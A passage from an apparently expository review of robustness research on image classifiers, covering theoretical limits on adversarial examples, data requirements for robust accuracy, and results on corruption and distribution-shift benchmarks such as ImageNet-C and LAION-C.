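Between the first row and the last, errors become ten million times rarer, but the nearest error is only 2.6 times as far away. This is because the tail of the normal curve falls off so fast that a small step outwards greatly reduces the probability. Making errors in noise a thousand times rarer therefore helps users who meet only random noise a lot, but gives very little protection against an attacker.

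Current networks are also far from such low error rates. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so one might hope that a cleverly curved boundary would keep rare errors farther away. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits this hope. It is a relative of the old result that, among all fields of a given area, a circular one needs the least fence. Here the "area" is the probability that a noisy copy of an image lands in a region E, and the "fence" is the probability of landing just outside it. The shape with the least probability just outside it is a half-space. If E has probability μ, then for any distance ε

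$$P\big[d(x, E) \le \varepsilon\big] \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

Setting ε to the half-space distance, −σΦ⁻¹(μ), makes the right-hand side Φ(0), which is one half. So at least half of all noisy copies lie within that distance of an error, however the classifier was designed or trained.

The inequality applies to the noisy copies, not the original image. Mathematically, a classifier could get wrong only the 1% of noisy copies that lie farthest from the original, whatever their direction. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.1, the original would then be about 5.7 away from the nearest error, although a typical noisy copy would be very close to an error.

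Real networks mostly don't look like that. For many test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a PGD search could find. For most images, the two were close to the half-space relation. In one case, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. If the boundary were flat, the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, so the relation can be far off if the noise misses the nearest part of the failure region.

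An adversarially trained MNIST network was a clear exception. It resisted small attacks, but its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which makes the decision boundary far from flat. The inputs it got wrong were now farther from the original images, in the region that the noise reaches.

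### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The noise results describe the inputs around one image at a time. Gilmer and colleagues studied a whole input distribution, using a task with two concentric spheres. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that gives a point on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. The point's distance from the center always gives the correct answer.

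They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that moved the point back onto its own sphere after every step, so that any error it found was a legitimate input with a known label. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 away, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. A typical point was therefore far closer to an error than to any other point a user was likely to encounter.

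The same kind of network behaved differently in fewer dimensions. With two dimensions and only 100 training points, it made no errors. Below 100 dimensions, the search found no errors, though some may have existed.

Gilmer and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. On a sphere in n dimensions, a single coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.045 for n = 500. Almost the whole surface is therefore close to the equator, wherever one chooses to put the poles. Now suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps these errors farthest from everything else is a round cap at one pole. But a cap that holds 1% of the surface has to reach down to 2.33 standard deviations from the equator, a height of about 0.10, and a typical point is only about that far from its edge. In general, if the classifier is right on a fraction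 p of the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$d(E) \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

By this formula, increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The team trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on training sets of various sizes. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the formula's limit, so on this task no method can push errors much farther away without also making them rarer.

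### A network with mostly wrong weights and almost no errors

One of the three designs was simple enough to analyse completely. This "quadratic network" has one hidden layer, which squares its inputs, and its decision reduces to whether

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 > 1$$

where the $z_i$ are the coordinates of the point after a rotation and the $\alpha_i$ are weights that depend on the network's parameters. The network is right on every point of both spheres exactly when all 500 weights are between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With an unlimited supply of new training points, training put every weight in this range, and the failure region on the spheres was empty.

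With a fixed training set of a million points, the network still made no errors on 20 million random test points, but most of its weights were outside the range. A figure caption in the paper gives 394 of the 500 weights outside and an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹, while a passage in the text gives 325 weights and 10⁻²⁰. The caption's figures seem safer, because another passage also gives 10⁻¹¹ and says that 80% of the weights were wrong.

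A network can be so accurate with so many wrong weights because a random point's length is spread across every direction, and weights that are too high cancel those that are too low. Random sampling would almost never produce a point exactly on one axis, but an attacker can move a point towards an axis whose weight is wrong, so that the errors no longer cancel. If that weight is 1.1, a point of the inner sphere that lies on the axis scores 1.1, and the network wrongly assigns it to the outer sphere.

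The quadratic network started without errors and acquired them in further training. At the start, all 500 weights were in the correct range, and the network gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9984 on the inner sphere and 0.9994 on the outer one. Cross-entropy loss penalizes any probability below 1, so training kept adjusting the weights to raise these probabilities on typical points. Some weights left the correct range, but this barely raised the average loss because the affected points almost never came up.

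### Do images behave like the spheres?

If the sphere theorem held for photographs, robust training could succeed only by lowering the ordinary error rate, which the previous section showed it usually raises. Gilmer and colleagues checked MNIST and found that the error rate limits the distance to errors much less tightly there. They constructed an artificial failure region that contained 1% of the images but whose average distance from the images was 6.59. An ordinary network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. Adversarial training doubled the error rate to 1.4% but increased the distance almost fourfold, to about 5.0, although a better search might find closer errors. Errors can become both more common and more distant because MNIST images vary mainly along about 100 directions, and a failure region can lie at the far end of one of them.

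Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to measure concentration for any dataset. A distribution is concentrated if every region with a modest probability, such as 1%, is a short distance from almost all inputs; the sphere is an extreme case. On standard image datasets, they found that concentration would allow much more robustness than the best adversarially trained networks achieved. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) summarises this finding as showing that concentration explains only a small part of image classifiers' vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) reached the same conclusion with tighter estimates.

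Other proofs reach opposite conclusions, depending on what they assume about the data. According to the review in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), adversarial examples are inevitable even for a perfect classifier if the inputs are spread widely enough over a high-dimensional cube, but avoidable if each class occupies a small enough part of the space. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible combinations of pixels, so the second assumption seems closer to the truth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

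There is also more direct evidence that accurate and robust classifiers exist. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that differently labelled images in real datasets are well separated, and proved that a classifier whose output changes slowly enough from one image to the next could be both accurate and robust on these datasets. The result covers only the collected images, and a class with few examples may look better separated than it is. But it suggests that the separation between classes allows a much smaller failure region, and that the obstacle is training a classifier that achieves it.

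### Curves that cross themselves

One weakness of the spheres as a model of vision is that nobody can look at a point in 500 dimensions and judge whether an error is excusable. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built a task that people can do by eye. Each input is a 60 × 60 picture of a curve, and the classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws the curve from a list of 1,200 numbers and computes the label from the coordinates, so it can produce a practically unlimited number of correctly labelled pictures.

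A standard image network trained on 66 million pictures, with none repeated, was 98.75% accurate on new ones. The same training with about 33,000 pictures, used repeatedly, reached 89.35%. Most of the remaining errors were hard cases. About 53% of the misclassified curves were within the smallest distance tested of a curve with the opposite label, compared with 6% of ordinary curves. The crossing is hard for a person to see in many of the misclassified curves.

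Kindermans and Staats then attacked the network in two ways. A PGD attack that changed the pixels by a total length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut its accuracy to 12.86% and worked on easy and hard pictures alike. The other attack could change only the 1,200 numbers behind the curve, so every result was a picture the program might have drawn, and the program recomputed the label each time. The network was still 94.8% accurate at the most damaging of nine attack sizes. Restricting the search to realistic inputs removed more than 90% of the adversarial errors, and those that remained tended to be closer to the true boundary than typical curves. The two attacks measure length in different units, so the comparison is inexact, but the restricted attack was no more effective when allowed larger changes.

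The natural explanation is that the network never saw pictures with slightly altered pixels in training. Kindermans and Staats tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the training pictures. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on hard curves. This is a strong result for data augmentation, which added a kind of input that had been missing from training and removed most of the errors on it.

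This result will probably be harder to repeat with photographs. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the pictures, noise training gave 88.52% accuracy under an attack of the same strength per pixel. The space around realistic pictures grows so quickly with the number of pixels that covering it takes more and more data. Noise training was also much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have far fewer images and less reliable labels. On the spheres, the search found errors among the realistic inputs themselves.

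The experiment also tested networks on unfamiliar inputs, using a second program that drew smoother, less varied curves by a different formula. On the original, wavier curves, a network trained on the smoother ones had an error rate of 2.41%, roughly double the 1.25% of the network trained on the wavier ones. On the smoother curves, the network trained on the wavier ones did nearly as well as the one trained on the smoother ones, with error rates of 1.28% and 1.05% respectively.

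### Robust accuracy can need far more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a training set large enough for good ordinary accuracy can be far too small for robust accuracy. In their main model, each of the two classes is a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the clouds overlap heavily in every feature. A classifier can tell them apart only by combining many features.

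Suppose there are a million features, each with an average of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and with noise of standard deviation 10. Which class has the higher average differs by feature and has to be learned from examples. A learner that sees a single training example can use its feature values as weights. On a new input of the same class, the products of weights and features add up to about 1,000,000, give or take 100,000, so the classifier is almost always right. Now let an attacker change each feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers this total. The weights are mostly noise and average about 8 in size, so the attack subtracts 0.25 × 8 × 1,000,000, or about 2,000,000, and the classifier gets the input wrong. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in the weights shrinks by a factor of five. The same attack then subtracts only about 450,000, and the classifier still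 gets the input right.

Schmidt and colleagues show that no learning method can avoid this need for more data. One example can be enough for an ordinary error rate below 1%, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as ε²√d, where ε is the size of the attack on each feature and d is the number of features. With much less data, a classifier does little better under attack than one that always gives the same answer. The bound also applies to a kind of distribution shift, because the attacker can succeed by moving every input in a class by the same small amount.

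The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In a second model, every feature is either +1 or −1. A classifier can then round each feature before using it, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough for robust accuracy. MNIST is close to this model because its pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of examples it needed. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

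Photographs don't form two round clouds, and Schmidt and colleagues point out that they might be easier, either because the noise is smaller or because the network's design already contains some knowledge of what images are like. Still, the main prediction fits results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a set of photographed house numbers), where reaching a given accuracy took many more examples under attack than without one. The gains from generated images on CIFAR-10 fit the theorem less well, because the theorem applies only to independent examples and the generators learned from the original training images.

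### Correct labels can still raise the ordinary error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adding correctly labelled examples can do harm, although more examples usually help. They studied linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. They assumed that the labels contain no noise, that some set of weights predicts every label exactly, and that there are fewer examples than features. Many sets of weights then fit the data exactly, and the learner picks the set whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

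The problem can arise with only three features. Suppose the true rule is 4 times the first feature, plus 0 times the second, plus 5 times the third. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the label 5. The learner correctly gives the third feature a weight of 5 and leaves the others at 0. If we add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct label, 4, the first two weights must add up to 4, and the smallest choice is 2 and 2. The first weight has improved from 0 to 2, but the second was right at 0 and is now wrong.

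Whether this exchange lowers the error depends on how much each feature varies in use. If the two features are uncorrelated and the average square is 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the expected squared error rises from 16 to 44. If both average squares are 1, it falls from 16 to 8. Raghunathan and colleagues give conditions under which added data is safe, such as when all features vary equally and independently, or when the examples cover every direction so that only the true weights fit.

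They also show an example where the harm falls on uncommon inputs. The true function is a staircase, and most training points lie on a few of its steps. A smooth curve fitted to the original points is nearly a straight line and does well everywhere. Adding correctly labelled points close to the originals forces the curve to follow the flat steps there, which makes it very inaccurate in the tails, where inputs are rare.

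The mechanism is plausible for neural networks, although they are not linear regressions and their training doesn't find the smallest weights in any simple sense. They usually have enough parameters to fit their training data in many ways, and training is more likely to produce some of these fits than others. The harm should fade as the training set grows, unlike the conflict in the work of Tsipras and colleagues, which no amount of data can remove. On CIFAR-10, the gap in ordinary accuracy between standard and adversarial training did shrink with more labelled images.

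The analysis also suggests a remedy, robust self-training. The developer first trains an ordinary network, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled images, and then trains a robust network on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in the linear setting with unlimited unlabelled data, this never raises the ordinary error. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 extra images, it raised the ordinary accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training without the extra images still had a higher accuracy on unaltered images, 95.2%. The remedy probably helps less with rare inputs, because the unlabelled set may contain few of them and the robust network learns the first network's mistakes in labelling them.

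### Adversarial training can raise the robust error

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, describe a case in which adversarial training lowers both ordinary accuracy and robustness. Their theorem's main assumptions are that the classifier is linear, the labels contain no noise, there are fewer training examples than features, and the attack concentrates on the feature that determines the label, which they call a directed attack. Its everyday counterparts are changes that hide part of the object itself, such as a sticker on a stop sign or the blur of a flying bird.

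In one example, each input has 1,000 features. The first is 6 for one class and −6 for the other, and the remaining 999 are random numbers unrelated to the label. The attacker can change the first feature by up to 4.5, which never reverses its sign, so the correct label stays the same. With only 50 training examples and so many irrelevant features, some combination of the irrelevant ones will separate the two classes in the training set by chance, with a margin of about 4.5.

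Ordinary training puts more weight on the first feature, whose real margin of 6 is larger than this accidental margin of 4.5. In adversarial training, the attack shrinks the first feature's margin to 1.5, so the classifier relies mainly on the accidental one. With noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem's formula gives an error rate under attack of about 2% after ordinary training and about 31% after adversarial training. Adversarial training also raises the error rate on unaltered inputs from practically zero to about 2%, so nearly all of those errors are new. Under the theorem's assumptions, every increase in the size of the training attack raises the error rate under attack.

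Experiments with images showed the same reversal. Clarysse and colleagues trained networks to tell water birds from land birds and let the attacker darken or brighten the bird. Adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than about 200 training images and lowered it with more. When the attack was motion blur, adversarial training hurt at 20 images and helped at 50. On small subsets of CIFAR-10, with an attack that blacks out a 2 × 2 square, searching more thoroughly for attacks during training raised the robust error, although the usual advice is to search more thoroughly.

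Two of the assumptions fail for most benchmark work, which uses tens of thousands of images and attacks that leave the object clearly visible. They are more realistic for a rare class, which may have only a few dozen examples and may often appear in bad light or behind an obstacle. A rare class in a large dataset differs from a small dataset because the network can learn useful features from the other classes. But the bird network had already been trained on ImageNet, and adversarial training on a few bird photographs still made it less robust.

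## Benchmark tests on perturbations and conditions left out of training

Clarysse and colleagues tested their bird networks against the same kind of attack they had used in training. Nobody can choose what will be wrong with the photographs a classifier receives in use, so it is also important to test classifiers on alterations that training left out. To do this, researchers train one network in the ordinary way and another with some augmentation or robust method, then run both on test images with alterations that neither has seen.

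The standard benchmarks of this kind are ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, from Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich. They consist of ordinary test images altered by 15 corruptions, including several kinds of noise and blur, fog, snow, low contrast and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every test image has 75 altered versions. By convention, developers keep these 15 corruptions out of training augmentation, and the main score is an average over all of them.

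### The fog and contrast losses

An early result from this benchmark still shapes the subject. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images with Gaussian noise and compared it with an ordinary network of the same design. These are the accuracies, averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise augmentation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 38.7% | 67.5% | +28.8 |
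| Impulse noise | 38.0% | 66.4% | +28.4 |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% | +13.0 |
| Pixelation | 42.8% | 51.8% | +9.0 |
| JPEG compression | 56.2% | 63.6% | +7.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 46.8% | 51.6% | +4.8 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% | +3.1 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6% | 33.0% | +1.4 |
| Brightness | 68.6% | 68.8% | +0.2 |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | −6.0 |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | −6.2 |
| **Average** | **45.0%** | **52.6%** | **+7.6** |

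The average covers 11 corruptions because the team left out Gaussian noise, which the network had trained on, and couldn't run three others. About two thirds of the gain comes from shot noise and impulse noise, which closely resemble the training noise. The average over the other nine corruptions rises only from 46.4% to 49.4%.

The drop on fog means that, on at least 6 in every 100 foggy images, the ordinary network is right and the noise-trained network is wrong. The failure region therefore moved, even though the average improved by a good margin.

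On CIFAR-10 the losses were larger. Adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.7% to 55.3%. A network trained on mild Gaussian noise (σ up to 0.1) scored only 19.4% on the same images, where guessing would give 10%, even though its average accuracy over all the corruptions rose from 76.3% to 81.2%.

Ford and colleagues also found that the results depend on how the images are stored. The public ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, and compression adds faint artifacts on top of each corruption. On the most severe Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate on images with the noise added directly, but only 10% accurate on the compressed files, although people can barely see the difference. Testing only on the public files would have missed the network's losses on fog and contrast. Those losses almost vanish after compression, mainly because it hurts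 the ordinary network more on those two corruptions.

### What an average over corruptions hides

The fog and contrast losses show up only in the separate results, so a full table like the one above is much more informative than its bottom row alone.

The average also gives every corruption the same weight, however often it occurs in use. Noise augmentation gained 28.8 points on shot noise and lost 6.0 on fog. If these were the only two corruptions in a camera's images, the ordinary network would do better when fog was more than about five times as common as shot noise.

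Different ways of averaging can even disagree about whether a method helped. Besides plain accuracy, researchers report the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides the model's errors on each corruption by those of a baseline model $f_0$ before averaging:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\sum_{s} E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s} E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

Here $E_{k,s}(f)$ is the error rate of model f on corruption k at severity s, and K is the number of corruptions. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.3% to 81.0%. But its mCE was 108, where 100 is the ordinary network's score and lower is better. On brightness changes, the error rate rose by 7.9 points, from 5.1% to 13.0%, or to about two and a half times its original value. On speckle noise it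 fell by 11.4 points, from 29.6% to 18.2%, a larger change in points but a smaller one in ratio. A method can therefore raise average accuracy by reducing errors on the hardest corruptions and still get a worse mCE by adding errors on easy ones.

Averaging over severities can hide a sharp drop in accuracy between one level and the next. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) trained many networks on clean MNIST digits and digits with very mild noise, then tested them at ten evenly spaced noise levels. They picked the networks that did best at the fourth level and looked at their accuracy at higher levels. With ordinary training, a small network's accuracy fell from 77.8% at the fourth level to 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth. A much larger network's fell from 97.4% to 84.0% and then 54.8%.

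With a version of Mixup, the small network declined more slowly, scoring 93.2%, 84.1% and 69.2% at the same noise levels. The larger network did worse with it than with ordinary training at all three levels, and ended at 26.6%. Picking networks for their score at one level probably exaggerates the drop to the next a little, but not enough to explain falls of 30 points. A network that tolerates one amount of noise may not tolerate slightly more, and an augmentation that helped one design may not help another.

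### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues examined spatial frequency to explain why training on noise would make a network worse in fog. Any picture can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur or grain. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is in fine detail than in a photograph. Fog and contrast changes mainly alter the low frequencies.

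Yin and colleagues proposed that noise augmentation and adversarial training both teach a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. This would protect it from noise and many kinds of blur, but make it more vulnerable to anything that disturbs those patterns.

Researchers added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The two robust networks made far fewer errors at high frequencies but slightly more at the lowest. The researchers then added random noise restricted to a band of frequencies. In the narrowest low-frequency band, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either robust network.

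The most convincing test used no noise in training. The researchers filtered fine detail out of every image before it reached the network, which forced the network to use the low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. On ImageNet, the opposite filter, which removes broad patterns, raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it on the noise corruptions. A bias towards one end of the frequency spectrum therefore seems enough to produce the pattern that Ford and colleagues found.

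The errors that an attacker finds also shift toward low frequencies after adversarial training. The PGD search produced changes spread over all frequencies when it attacked the ordinary network, but its successful changes against the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low frequencies, much as the content of photographs is.

Frequency does not fully explain the fog problem, because training on low-frequency noise did not solve it. Yin and colleagues made a "fog noise" with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog images fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the most severe. They suggest that a network can do without fine detail but not without the low frequencies, which hold most of the information in a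 photograph. It may also matter that fog noise doesn't look like fog, since two alterations can have the same strength at each frequency and very different shapes.

AutoAugment, a broader augmentation, worked better. It applies a varied mixture of image transformations that a search program selected for accuracy on ordinary images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes, because those are in the benchmark, and average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was still 86.1%, against 77.3% for ordinary training. Accuracy improved on every corruption except pixelation, where it fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. On contrast, the main weakness of noise augmentation, it rose from 82.3% to 95.3%. The wave-pattern test still found frequencies at which the AutoAugment network was worse than the ordinary one, so its failure region had also moved, but in ways that barely lowered its accuracy on this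 benchmark.

In another experiment, classifiers were trained on all the corruptions but one and tested on the one left out. Accuracy on the missing corruption was higher than with ordinary training in 12 of the 13 cases that could be run, but the gains varied widely. On shot noise, with other kinds of noise still in training, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 93.4%. On fog it rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, and on brightness it fell from 94.9% to 94.1%. Fog and brightness left less room for improvement because accuracy on them was already high, but the size of the gain also seems to depend on whether training included a corruption similar to the missing one.

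### How similar is the training to the test?

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tested this suspicion with measurements in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They found that networks trained on shifted and rotated images did well on motion blur, even though blur was not one of the training augmentations. Networks trained on colour changes did not do well on it. The augmentation program overlaid several shifted copies of an image, which looks like blur, so training on shifted images had in effect included the corruption it was supposed to leave out.

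To measure similarity, they took a network trained with only standard augmentation and used the activity of its last hidden layer, $\hat f(x)$, as a description of image x. An alteration t is then described by the average change it causes:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big]$$

The distance from an augmentation scheme to a corruption, which they call the minimal sample distance, is the gap between the corruption's average description and the *closest* of 100,000 alterations drawn from the scheme:

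$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \big\|$$

Here A is the set of sampled augmentations, and c is a random instance of the corruption.

They used the closest sample rather than the average one because of a small experiment in which they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The share of training images with impulse noise could fall almost to zero before the error rate rose noticeably. This is encouraging, because it means networks can learn an alteration that is very uncommon in training, as long as it is there at all. But the result concerns rare alterations of common objects, so it may not carry over to rare objects.

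The team then trained a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple transformations and tested every network on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error rate was above 0.6, so schemes whose samples were closer to the corruption generally led to fewer errors. The measure worked poorly on brightness, and it did not predict AutoAugment's success on fog.

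If similarity drives the gains, they should shrink on corruptions chosen to be dissimilar. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten farthest from the old benchmark, adjusted so that a network with standard augmentation found the new set about as hard as the old one. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any other augmentation did. The error rates on ImageNet were:

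| Augmentation | Original corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain over standard, original | Gain over standard, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, lost almost all its advantage on the new benchmark. AugMix, which blends chains of simple transformations, kept more than half. The two were practically tied on the old benchmark, so its scores couldn't be used to distinguish a narrow improvement from a broad one.

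On one of the ten new CIFAR-10 corruptions, Patch Gaussian raised the error rate from 42.9% to 59.5%. On ImageNet, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would only match standard augmentation on average if two of the ten new corruptions were left out. Several strong networks that don't get their robustness mainly from augmentation did about equally well on the original and new corruptions, so the new ones are not simply harder.

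AugMix and DeepAugment produce fairly large gains on dissimilar corruptions. A scheme with many different transformations is more likely to include one close to a corruption that appears later, and Mintun and colleagues found that adding dissimilar transformations to a scheme did little harm. Still, much of the improvement on the original benchmark comes from transformations that resemble its corruptions, so a 17-point gain there does not imply a 17-point gain on corruptions in general.

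### Corruptions that are new to web-trained models

ImageNet's training photographs are mostly clean, so blurred or noisy test images were new to the networks of 2019. Many current vision models learn from billions of images scraped from the web, many of which are blurry, noisy or over-compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found examples of each category. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model generalizes well, or only that it saw similar corruptions in training.

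They designed six alterations strange enough to be scarce even on the web:

- rebuilding the image as a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours
- shifting horizontal strips and colour channels, like a faulty screen
- redrawing the image as bent vertical lines
- covering it with geometric shapes
- covering it with patches from other pictures ("stickers")
- brightening and darkening alternate squares of a grid

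LAION-C scored about 70 and ImageNet-C about 40 on a standard measure of how much an image collection differs from the web images. This supports the claim that LAION-C's alterations are less familiar, but it can't prove that no model's training data included any of them.

The team tested 58 vision models, plus two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models sorted images into 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Nineteen people with normal vision did the same task in a darkened laboratory, for 11,400 trials in all. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had another 2 seconds to answer.

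The best models matched or beat the best people. They performed about equally well on mosaics, faulty-screen images and vertical lines, although people still did better at the strongest setting of the vertical lines. On stickers, shapes and the brightness grid, the best model did much better than people. In studies from 2018 and 2019, people had easily beaten the networks.

The comparison somewhat favors the models, because it takes the best of 58 for each alteration and because 2.5 seconds is a short time for a person to work out a puzzle picture. The change since 2019 is too large for these advantages to account for all of it. But models can match people and still make many errors. One large web-trained model was right on 99.8% of the undistorted images and on only 24.6% of those with stickers.

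Li, Klein and colleagues also compared which images people and models got wrong. Their measure of agreement is 1 if two observers err on the same images and 0 if their errors overlap no more than expected by chance. It ranged from 0 to 0.4 between people and models. A model can therefore match a person's accuracy and still fail on images that any person would get right, which is a problem for users who judge a classifier by what looks easy to them.

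To check that the distorted images still contained enough information, the team trained the same large model further on images with the six alterations. Accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, while accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. So augmentation works very well for alterations the developer knows about, but those nobody thought to include remain a problem.

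### Shifts that no program produced

In a natural distribution shift, the test images come from a different source rather than from a program that corrupts existing images. For ImageNet, examples include a new set of photographs of the same classes and ImageNet-R, which shows the classes as paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Networks that are more accurate on ordinary images tend to be more accurate on shifted ones too, so a gain under shift may just reflect higher ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed "effective robustness", which is a network's accuracy on the shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from its ordinary accuracy by the trend among other networks. If networks with 80% ordinary accuracy typically score 60% under the shift and a new one with the same ordinary accuracy scores 63%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

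Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) notes that their study and a follow-up by Miller and colleagues together covered over two hundred models, from convolutional networks to nearest-neighbour methods. Hendrycks and colleagues, using other datasets, found that some augmentations did help on natural shifts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right, since the gains should carry over when the artificial corruption resembles the natural one, but they did not test this on natural images.

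More varied training data seems to help more reliably. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned web images, is much more accurate on several ImageNet variants than networks that had smaller training sets but are equally accurate on ordinary test images. According to the review by Li, Hong and colleagues, later work traced most of this advantage to the diversity of CLIP's data. In their own experiments, however, a mild shift of a kind scarce in that data could reduce accuracy more in CLIP models adapted to new tasks than in networks trained from scratch.

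Nearly all these benchmarks change how or where objects appear but keep the same kinds of objects. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes shifts in background or style from objects wholly absent from the training data, and covers only the shifts. A charcoal drawing of a chair is a fair test of whether a network can recognise chairs in general, but it gives little idea of what the network will do with an object it has no label for.

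### Does adversarial robustness survive a shift?

The robust accuracies on RobustBench come from attacks on images much like the training images. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much of that robustness remains when the images or the attacks change. They tested 706 robust models on 23 shifts in the images (the 15 corruptions and eight natural variants of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet), attacking the shifted images with the kind of attack used in training. Separately, they tested the models on unshifted images with six attacks not used in training, such as larger pixel changes, recolouring and slight warping.

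Four CIFAR-10 networks show the range of results:

| Network | Ordinary images, no attack | Ordinary images, familiar attack | Shifted images, familiar attack | Ordinary images, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 50 million generated images (2023) | 93.2% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| HE, an adversarial training variant (2020) | 85.1% | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| One-step adversarial training (2020) | 83.3% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 24.8% |
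| CARD-Deck, designed for corruptions | 96.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

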